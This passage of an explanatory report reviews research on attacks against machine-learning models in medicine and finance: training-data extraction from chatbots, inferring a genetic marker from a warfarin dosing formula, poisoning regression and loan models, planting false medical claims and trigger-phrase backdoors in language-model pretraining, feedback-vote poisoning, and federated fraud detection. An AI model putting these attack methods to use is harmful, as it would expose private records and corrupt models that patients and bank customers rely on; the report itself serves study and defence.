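On the essays and clinical cases, the penalty reduced memorisation nearly to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy in predicting new text. Differential privacy matched this only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and several standard remedies for overfitting barely helped. The penalty also protected the 20 rare records in the mixed set with almost no loss of accuracy. However, it offers no mathematical guarantee, and the final model learns directly from only half of the data. The team did not test it on financial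 documents or against an attacker who trains shadow models.

### Forgotten or only hidden

An attack on ChatGPT gives another reason to doubt defences that train a model to withhold information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an unusual input that made ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, stop replying conversationally and sometimes repeat its training data. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, confirmed by matching them against nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as contact information from an email signature. The attacker could not choose whose details would appear.

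An ordinary test, which gives a model the beginning of a passage to complete, would have missed most of this memorized text. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of 1,000 passages that it had already output in the attack, while a related model without the conversational training completed 75%. The chat training had made the passages harder to extract but had not removed them from the model. The attack did not work on the other commercial models tested. The researchers told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing.

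In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples with two attacks, one of which used further fine-tuning to undo a chatbot's alignment training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models reproduced more than five times as much of the novel *Gone Girl* as the baseline did. A bank that fine-tunes a commercial model could therefore weaken the developer's protections.

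The amount of training text that can be extracted varies widely between models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. On downloadable chat models, the best method in *Retracing the Past* (2025) extracted exact passages in 2.8% to 6.0% of cases.

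How well a model repeats famous books is also a poor guide to how well it would repeat private letters, since many copies of those books are online. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that downloadable models also repeat examples from the later stages of training that turn them into assistants. This finding is more relevant to a bank, because the bank's own fine-tuning data would enter at a similar stage.

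### What a bank can infer

These experiments suggest that a bank's language model can memorise details that the rest of a document does not predict, such as account numbers, even if the model performs well on average. Models of very different sizes memorised such details, and they did so from several kinds of document.

These results do not show how often a bank's model would leak customer details. Real customer records are harder to guess than "John Doe", so an attack would succeed less often on a model that had not been trained on them, and a successful extraction would be stronger evidence of memorisation. Monthly statements repeat the same customer's details, which might increase memorisation, while a training set of millions of documents should reduce it. A model that writes letters may also memorise more than one that only sorts them, because it is trained to produce text containing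 the details. The Enron attack also used the model's probabilities, whereas a customer using a bank's chat assistant sees only its replies.

Before releasing a model, a bank could measure the risk by planting invented account numbers in its training documents, fine-tuning the model with its usual settings and calculating the numbers' exposure. To check real details, it could train two models on separate groups of customers and compare them, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did. It would need to keep each customer's documents in one group, because otherwise both models could memorise the same account number and the comparison would not reveal it.

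## Attacks on a drug-dosing model and a loan-pricing model

Many models in medicine and finance are far simpler than language models. A linear regression model multiplies each fact about a person by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It may have only a few dozen weights, too few to store anyone's record. An attacker can still use such a model's output to infer facts about a person (model inversion) or corrupt its training data (data poisoning).

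Researchers have attacked models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, both to infer private data and to corrupt the predictions. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) correctly inferred a genetic marker for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for guessing. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) added false records to the training data and changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. They also used this kind of attack on a model that predicts interest rates on loans.

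### Inferring a genetic marker from a dose

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start with a fixed dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose, so researchers have developed formulas that predict the dose from a patient's genes and other information.

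Fredrikson and colleagues trained such a formula on the records of 2,644 patients from an international research consortium. Their attacker wants to know which form of a VKORC1 marker a patient has: G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker has black-box access to the formula and knows the patient's stable dose, age, race, height and weight, and sometimes the rest of the record apart from the genes. The attacker also knows how common each value is among patients and how large the formula's errors usually are, which researchers often publish with the formula. The attack has four steps:

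1. The attacker lists every record the patient could have, combining the known facts with each possible value of the unknown ones.
2. The attacker runs each candidate record through the formula to get a predicted dose.
3. The attacker gives each candidate a weight, which is higher if its values are common and if its predicted dose is close to the patient's real dose.
4. The attacker adds up the weights for each form of the marker and picks the form with the highest total.

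In symbols, the total for one form of the marker is:

total = Σ P(real dose | predicted dose) × P(value 1) × P(value 2) × …

where the sum covers all candidate records with that form.

Suppose an attacker knows everything about a woman except her marker. Her stable dose is 25 mg a week, and the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The numbers in this table are invented.

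| Marker | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 25 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 44 mg | 0.16 | 0.06 | 10% |
| A/G | 34% | 34 mg | 0.67 | 0.23 | 39% |
| A/A | 30% | 24 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 51% |

The fit is exp(−(25 − predicted dose)² / (2 × 10²)). Knowing the dose changes the attacker's best guess from G/G to A/A.

The attack did not work for CYP2C9, where it was no more accurate than always guessing the most common form, which about 75% of patients have. Even for VKORC1, the harm to a patient would probably be small, because the marker mainly shows how sensitive someone is to warfarin and the attacker already knows the dose. The same method would do more harm if used on a model whose inputs include, for example, a psychiatric diagnosis.

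### What it cost to protect the marker

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained the formula with differential privacy, using a method that adds random noise to the error score that training minimises. With a privacy budget (ε) of 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about five percentage points better than guessing, but the protection weakened at budgets of 5 and above.

To test how the noise would affect patients, the team simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from 853 people outside the training data and simulated starting each one on warfarin at three different doses: the standard 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary formula, and a dose from a private formula. A mathematical model of the body's response to warfarin predicted how fast their blood would clot over 90 days. At each simulated clinic visit, the program adjusted the dose by the rules of a real trial. The team then used published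 rates to convert the clotting times into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

With a privacy budget of 5 or less, patients on the private formula did worse than patients on the standard dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk of death or another serious outcome. The private formula reduced the risk of stroke and death only at budgets of 20 or more, and budgets that large gave the genetic marker little protection. A hospital worried about genetic privacy would have done better to use the standard dose, which needs no genetic data. However, randomised trials had not yet shown that genetic dosing helps real patients, so it was unclear how much patients would lose without it.

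*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) used data from the same patients but avoided most of this loss of accuracy by adding noise to the finished weights instead. At a privacy budget of 0.2, an idealised version of the method had a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and real doses) of 1.82 on the paper's scale, compared with 22.57 for the earlier method. A practical version did almost as well, and the simulated risks to patients also fell.

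But the attack also worked better, identifying the marker for 45% of patients instead of 35%. Guessing achieves about 35%, so the earlier method had protected the marker by making the formula nearly useless. Wu and colleagues showed mathematically that, in general, a more accurate model is easier to invert. Researchers have since measured how much performance medical imaging models lose under differential privacy as well.

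### Population patterns and personal leaks

Shokri and colleagues' general objection to model inversion applies here: an inference based on a correlation in the whole population may not be a privacy breach by the model. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They compare such inferences to one drawn from the finding that smoking causes cancer. Anyone can use that finding to infer that a smoker has a raised risk, without violating the smoker's privacy.

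The link between VKORC1 and warfarin doses is medical knowledge of the same kind. According to *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, a review of the field, the drug's package insert has included a table for choosing a dose by genotype since 2010. An attacker could use that table in reverse to guess a patient's genotype from their dose, without any model.

The 2014 results mostly support this objection. The attack was only three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so about 19 points of its 22-point advantage over guessing would have applied to people who never contributed a record. The other three points are a small leak about the training patients, but a gap of this kind persisted when the team divided the patients in 100 other ways.

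Guessing the most common form is also too weak a comparison. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) found that some prominent attacks on anonymised data overstated the risk because they lacked a correct baseline for statistical inference. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who has similar data but no access to the model. Fredrikson and colleagues came close to this comparison when they trained a separate model to predict VKORC1 directly. That model was about five points more accurate than the attack, so someone with enough patient records could predict VKORC1 without the dosing formula.

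Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made the comparison in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, using models trained on Texas hospital records. Each attacker picked the 100 patients they judged most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what share of those patients were Hispanic.

| Records the attacker already had | Without the model | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
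| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model barely helped an attacker who had 5,000 records, but white-box access doubled the success rate of one who had only 50. Differential privacy did not prevent this, because the attacker was learning about the population. The inferences could also be used against people outside the training data. Jayaraman and Evans therefore treat such inferences as a real privacy risk when the attacker does not already know the population's patterns.

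Differential privacy does help against a narrower attack. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) considers an attacker who tries to infer a training patient's VKORC1 form from the effect of that patient's record on the warfarin formula. Noise small enough to keep the predicted doses satisfactory gave meaningful protection. Differential privacy can limit the risk to patients from contributing their data, but it cannot hide a correlation that makes the formula useful.

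The correlation between warfarin dose and the genetic marker is public, so a hospital can best protect the marker by keeping patients' doses confidential. The risk is greater when a model contains patterns that outsiders could not find elsewhere, such as a link between spending habits and illness in an insurer's private data.

### How one false record tilts a line

Poisoning a linear model requires no access to anyone's private facts. Suppose a lender has five past loans, to borrowers with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 missed payments, at interest rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. Linear regression finds the line with the smallest total squared error, which here fits perfectly:

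rate = 6 + 2 × missed payments

An attacker adds one false loan, to a borrower with four missed payments at a rate of 6%. The best line is now:

rate = 7 + 1 × missed payments

The model sets an interest rate of 11% instead of 14% for the riskiest borrower, and 7% instead of 6% for a borrower with a perfect history. The average squared error on the five genuine loans rises from 0 to 3.

If the false 6% loan had gone to a borrower with two missed payments, every predicted rate would have fallen by about 0.67 points and the slope would not have changed. The average squared error would have been only 0.44. False records near the end of the line do more damage because they can change its slope.

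With dozens of facts per loan and many false records, an attacker cannot find the best positions by hand. Jagielski and colleagues describe the task as a two-level optimisation problem:

choose F to maximise W(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ F, θ)

D is the real training data, F the set of false records, and θ the model's weights. L is the training loss, V a set of real records used to measure the damage, and W the model's error on V. At the inner level, the lender trains the model as usual on D and F together. At the outer level, the attacker chooses F to maximize the trained model's error on real records.

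The two levels make the problem difficult because every change to a false record changes the trained model. But for linear regression, the attacker can calculate how a small change to one record shifts the weights. The attacker starts with copies of genuine records and switches their outcomes to the opposite extreme, such as a very low rate for a loan that had a high one. The attacker then adjusts each false record in the direction that most increases the model's error, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops rising.

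### Results for doses and loans

To test the attack, Jagielski and colleagues drew on two datasets, one covering 5,700 warfarin patients and the other a sample of 5,000 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lend to each other. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, and false records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data.

The table shows how much warfarin doses worsened when 20% of the records were false. The model was LASSO, a common type of linear regression that reduces the weights of less useful variables, often to zero.

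| Share of patients | Change in predicted dose |
|---|---|
| 75% | at least 93.49% |
| 50% | at least 139.31% |
| 25% | at least 224.08% |
| 10% | at least 358.89% |

The paper's detailed results show that the dose changed by at least 93.49% for 75% of patients and by at least 358.89% for 10% of all patients. Its introduction instead gives 93.49% as the average change for the 75%, and says that a tenth of that group had changes of 358.89%. With 8% false records, the dose still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

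A real dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so the largest changes would be overdoses or negative doses, and any clinic would notice a negative dose. A patient who needed 30 mg a week might be told to take 138 mg. A doctor would probably question that too, though smaller errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Blood tests would reveal a wrong starting dose within days or weeks.

The attack had less effect on the loan model than on the dosing model because the loan data did not follow a straight line closely, so the model's error was already high. With 20% false records, the attack raised LASSO's mean squared error to 0.0376, on a scale where the lowest interest rate is 0 and the highest is 1. That corresponds to a typical error of about 19% of the range, or nearly five percentage points if rates ran from 5% to 30%. An older attack, adapted for comparison, raised the mean squared error to 0.027.

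A much simpler attack did 11% more damage to this loan model than the optimised one. It generates false records with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then pushes their values to the extremes. The simpler attack took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the optimised attack.

The strongest attacks assumed that the attacker knew the training data, but false records designed using similar data did about as much damage to both the warfarin model and the loan model. The loan model was less realistic because its inputs included how much of the loan the borrower had repaid, which a lender cannot know when setting the rate. The experiment therefore shows that this type of model is vulnerable, but not how much an attack would change a real lender's prices.

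### Removing the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which looks for the set of records that a single line fits best. It needs an estimate of how many records are false, and works in three steps:

1. TRIM picks a random selection of records, leaving out as many as it assumes are false, and fits the model to them.
2. It measures the model's error on every record, including those left out, and keeps the records with the smallest errors.
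3. It fits the model again to the records it kept, and repeats the second and third steps until the error stops falling.

In the example with six loans, TRIM would leave out one. From five of the six possible starting selections, it removes the false loan and recovers the original line. But if it starts by leaving out the genuine loan with four missed payments, it fits a line that is too flat. That loan then has the largest error, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops with the false loan still included.

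The mathematical guarantee therefore covers only the best possible selection, which TRIM may not find. Let n be the number of genuine records and α the number of false records divided by n. For at least (1 − α) × n of the genuine records, the guarantee is:

mean squared error ≤ training loss without poisoning / (1 − α)

With one false record for every five genuine ones, α is 0.2, so the error on at least 80% of the genuine records is at most 25% above the original training loss. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 20%, which could include the records of patients with unusual needs. TRIM may discard these records because they fit the model badly.

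In practice, TRIM did much better than the guarantee. In every test with LASSO and ridge regression, another common type of linear model, its error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods were unreliable because they look for obvious outliers, and the false records resembled genuine ones. One of these methods, Huber regression, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model on a third dataset, of house prices.

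### A realistic share of false records

An attacker would struggle to control 20% of most training sets. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) notes that the warfarin dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. About a dozen average contributors would have to work together to reach 20%, but a single dishonest one could supply about 2%.

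They tested that amount with an attack that works without knowledge of the model. The attacker takes records similar to the training data, picks those with the highest or lowest doses, and switches each dose to the opposite extreme. Across seven types of model, including neural networks, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one typically fell by 21%. Huber regression was hardly affected this time, perhaps because the switched doses were easier to recognise as outliers than Jagielski and colleagues' optimised records.

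TRIM would be harder to use in practice than in this test, because Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of false records. A hospital would have to estimate that number. TRIM would leave some false records in the data if the estimate were too low, and discard useful genuine ones if it were too high.

Müller and colleagues proposed a version of TRIM called iTrim that estimates how many records are false. It runs TRIM repeatedly, assuming a larger share of false records each time, and measures the error on the records that remain. The error drops steeply while TRIM is removing false records and then levels off, so iTrim uses the share at which the levelling off begins. On the poisoned warfarin data, this brought the median error back to 8.51 mg. The defence took an average of 1.6 minutes per run in tests on 26 datasets. An attacker who knew about iTrim could make that point harder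 to detect by choosing less extreme doses, but such records would also do less damage.

Poisoning the loan data would be harder for an outsider. Lending Club's full dataset had 887,383 loans, so poisoning 2% of it would require almost 18,000 false ones. A borrower can lie about income, but the lender sets the interest rate, and the attack depends on false rates. The attacker would have to be able to alter the lender's records, as an employee or a data supplier might, whereas an outsider can try to poison a language model by posting false text online.

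Hospitals that pool their data could also check for false records by refitting the dosing formula without each contributor's records in turn, then investigating any contributor whose removal changes the doses sharply. This would take very little computing time for a linear model with 59 contributors, and it would work best when all the false records come from one contributor.

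## False medical claims planted in training text

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so the training data can include pages with false claims.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found that when false medical articles made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the model wrote more harmful medical text but scored as well as a clean model on standard medical benchmarks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Their backdoor made the models write gibberish, which a reader would notice at once, whereas false medical advice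 can look plausible.

### The attack on the Pile

Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sets of text that many developers have used. They class seven of the sets as open to text planted by outsiders, including YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They count Wikipedia as protected because its editors monitor it, though they concede that a well-timed false edit could still get in. Most of the Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl.

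According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times. The team used GPT-3.5 to write 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics per field and left the other topics alone for comparison. The 50,000 articles for each field cost less than $100. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, one article reported a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The experiment used only models that the team trained itself, although the hospital's summary implies that the team corrupted GPT-4 and Llama 2.

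Six of these models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 31 billion tokens of text, of which 0.5% or 1% came from false articles on one of the three fields. A seventh model trained on clean text. The team then tested much smaller shares of false articles about vaccines. The largest models in these tests had four billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens.

To measure harm, the team had each model continue short openings on aspects of a topic such as symptoms, risks or treatment. Clinicians read hundreds of the passages and judged which ones could harm a patient. At the higher shares, the corrupted models wrote more harmful text about both the attacked topics and other medical topics.

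The smallest share of false training tokens that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001%. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the result that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles, generated for $5, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points, or about one more harmful passage in every 21, because a relative increase that small could not be detected in a few hundred passages.

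The effect might be smaller in ordinary use. Six of the ten openings in the vaccine tests led towards risks, side effects or safety, where the false articles would have the most effect. The comparison was fair because the clean model received the same openings, but the two models might differ less when a patient asks when to get a booster.

### Why exam scores missed the damage

The corrupted models did about as well as the clean one on all five medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist of questions with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice exam questions. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and it can do that while still making false claims when it writes freely.

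The false articles also covered too few topics to noticeably change an average test score. MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, has 1,273 test questions in English. If ten of them concerned vaccines, and the corrupted model got all ten wrong where the clean model got them right, its score would be 0.8 percentage points lower. That difference is smaller than the standard error, which is more than one point on a test of that length.

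Another benchmark, PubMedQA, supplies a research abstract with each question, so the model can find the answer there and relies little on what it learned in training. Models this small probably also do badly on licensing questions, so their scores have little room to fall. Open questions about the attacked topics revealed the damage, but a developer would not know which topics an attacker had chosen.

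### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical terms. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple claims, each made up of two terms and a relationship, such as "aspirin / does not treat / haemorrhagic stroke".
2. The program finds the closest terms and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
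3. It checks whether the graph contains the claim. If the claim is negative, it reverses the result. The graph contains no entry saying that aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke, so the claim in the example passes.
4. It flags the answer if the graph does not support a claim.

The graph had 21,706 terms and 416,302 relationships extracted automatically from PubMed. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

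However, most of the test passages were harmful, so the second figure is better than it would be in practice. Together with the published accuracy of 78.1%, the two figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 70 were harmful, the check would flag about 590 at the same error rates. Only 64 of those would be harmful, so doctors would soon start ignoring the warnings.

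Many of these false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. When the team used another medical database, which mostly links synonyms and has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the check recognised only about 11% of the harmless claims. A new treatment would raise an alarm until someone added it to the graph. Claims with only two terms and a relationship also leave out details, such as the dose, that can make a treatment dangerous.

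The check works on any model's answers, whether or not an error comes from poisoning. NYU Langone describes it as easy to run on consumer hardware, but the version with the published results needs GPT-4 for the first step. A hospital using that version would have to send its model's answers, which might contain patient details, to an outside company.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

Collecting more training text makes an attack harder if the attacker must plant a fixed share of the text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the extra text offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

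Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models had far more clean text. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced normal text until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

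The table compares the two ways of counting. The middle column uses Alber and colleagues' false articles, at about 500 tokens each, and the last column uses Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Training text | Articles needed for a fixed share of 0.001% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 240 | 0.0035% |
| 100 billion tokens (4 billion parameters) | 2,000 | 0.00042% |
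| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 5,200 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens (the largest Llama 2 model) | 40,000 | 0.000021% |

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Alber and colleagues tested anything as large as the last row, but Alber and colleagues estimated that the 40,000 articles would cost less than $100. Even on the less favourable assumption, then, writing the false text would be cheap, though getting it into the training data would be harder.

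It is unclear which column applies to false medical advice. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the backdoor. But many accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines, and more clean text might dilute its effect. Alber and colleagues tested different shares of false text, so their results do not show whether 2,000 articles would still work in a collection 20 times as large.

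Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger part of the training text without planting a backdoor, and found that the model's error on clean text increased with the corrupted share. An attacker therefore needs much more text to make a model worse at everything than to make it respond to a single phrase.

### Filters and later training

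Neither Alber's team nor Souly's tested whether planted text would get through a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for public comments on websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. In simulations, planted comments survived text extraction on 71.9% of those pages, and a standard set of filters kept 5.5% of what remained. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. The estimate covers one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

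Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Filtering may therefore work better against the kind of attack Souly and colleagues studied than against false medical advice.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on short texts that favoured one brand over another, including Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine over Moderna's. The texts made up as little as 0.001% of the training tokens, the same share as in the vaccine experiment. The largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured brand in 63.7% of tests on average over three pairs of brands, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Training this model as a chat assistant reduced the difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The same training removed less of the effect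 in smaller models.

This suggests that Alber and colleagues' figures could overstate the risk from a finished assistant, because their models never had assistant training. Backdoors may be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining survived clean later training, especially in their larger models, while benchmark scores stayed normal. Souly and colleagues did not test assistant training, but in a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text.

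Alber and colleagues tried to fix their corrupted four-billion-parameter models by instructing them to follow medical evidence, supplying them with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful output. But models without assistant training are poor at following instructions and using supplied text, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial assistant.

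### When an assistant searches for sources

Many assistants now look up current sources before they answer. This could correct false claims learned in training, but it also gives attackers another target. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer* (2025) warns that attackers can poison the collections that medical assistants search. Such an attack does not require the developer to train a new model.

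The two routes can be hard to tell apart, as a case involving public chatbots shows. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her colleagues published two blog posts and two research reports about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real by that April, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. At least one of the reports stated that it was entirely made up.

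The chatbots might have learned about the condition in training or found it through a live search. A gap of only a few months makes search more likely for at least some of them, so this is not a confirmed case of data poisoning. False claims were also easier to plant about the invented disease than about vaccines, because no accurate pages about the disease existed to contradict them.

### Text from users and patients

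Outsiders can also supply training text directly, by using a chat service that learns from its users. Some developers periodically train their models on the conversations and ratings these services collect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could exploit this using only prompts and votes. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and upvotes the statement whenever it appears. Training on those votes makes the model more likely to repeat the statement to everyone.

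In tests on research models with seven billion parameters, this method planted facts about invented things and false financial news without reducing the models' general abilities. In the tests with invented things, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. One person could hardly supply that share of the feedback on a popular service, but the number of examples may matter more than the share here too. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to its success.

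A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records faces a similar problem, because those records include what patients type into forms and say to their doctors. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. In one, several hundred recruits visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms. AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes, record the symptoms as genuine, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes.

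Abtahi and colleagues estimate that paying recruits to report scripted symptoms to doctors would cost up to $200,000, but they give the scenario low confidence and know of no precedent. Their evidence that a few hundred false records would be enough to corrupt a model comes from laboratory studies, many of them on general datasets. Doctors would also examine the recruits and order tests, and normal results would go into the same records as the scripted symptoms. Most of their other scenarios involve an employee or other insider, who could alter records without hiring anyone.

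The evidence for this route consists of a laboratory demonstration with chat feedback and a hypothetical attack through clinical notes. The nearest real case is still Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016. Chang (2024), in *SoK*, found that security research on healthcare is highly unbalanced in the clinical settings and types of attacker covered.

Two common practices could increase the influence of a false statement in a clinical note. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, so the statement may appear many times in the training data. Researchers also share clinical models, including ones trained on hospital records, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out. A model corrupted at one hospital could end up in use at others.

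Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter website comments separately from the pages they appear on. A hospital could similarly label text that came from patients, then fine-tune one model with that text and one without it. If the two models gave different medical advice, staff could trace the difference to particular records. This method would need a second training run, and it would miss false statements that a doctor had already rewritten in a note.

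## Fraud detection models trained jointly by several banks

A criminal who steals money from an account at one bank may move it through accounts at several others. Each bank sees only the transfers into and out of its own accounts, so a fraud detector trained on one bank's records can miss patterns that would be clear in the combined data. With federated learning, banks can train one detector together by sharing changes to the model instead of transaction records.

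The model changes that banks share can still reveal customers' records. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed 79% of the fields in batches of 32 census records, compared with 58% for random guessing. A dishonest bank could also corrupt the shared detector. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in a single round of training. The usual way of hiding each bank's changes also makes a corrupted change harder to find. Neither experiment used bank transactions.

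### Why banks want to train together

When a large British bank tightens its checks, criminals move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker controls, according to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025). Banks pooled data against fraud as early as 2004, when the company Jaywing started a syndicate in which major banks shared data on fraudulent applications. But Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) point out in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* that privacy concerns, regulation and commercial secrecy often restrict such sharing.

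The UK and US governments ran prize challenges in 2022 and 2023 to find alternatives. In the financial crime track, teams used federated learning to detect suspicious payments. NIST, one of the organisers, says teams had to combine input privacy, which protects records during training, with output privacy, which limits what the results reveal. Swift, which runs the main messaging network for international payments, made the synthetic data with BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and the company MOSTLY AI, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*.

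In the last phase, "red teams" tested whether the other teams' systems were as private as claimed. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* lists Trūata as the winning red team in Britain. A team that included researchers from Delft won second prize, and TU Delft's *Paving the way for secure and private financial crime detection* describes the team's model as the most effective at detecting fraud.

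Swift then ran its own trials with 13 financial institutions. Swift (2025) reports that the joint model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement omits the share of frauds each model caught and the number of honest payments each flagged. Catching 80% of frauds instead of 40% would be a large gain, but a much smaller one if false alarms also doubled. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which would show whether the gain holds for frauds that were not simulated.

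### Federated averaging with two banks

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every bank.
2. Each bank trains the model on its own transactions, often for several passes, which changes the parameters.
3. Each bank subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, its update, to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the model. Banks with more data usually count for more.

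As a formula:

new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × (model from bank k − old model)

Here nₖ is the number of transactions at bank k and n is the total. Suppose one parameter sets how much a payment to a new payee raises the fraud score, and its current value is 0.40.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Parameter after local training | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Update | +0.20 | −0.20 |
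| Share of the average | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Contribution | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The new value is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.50, and both banks start the next round from there. Bank A's customers may rarely pay new payees unless someone has tricked them, while Bank B's customers often pay new payees for ordinary reasons. The joint model ends up with a value between those that would suit each bank.

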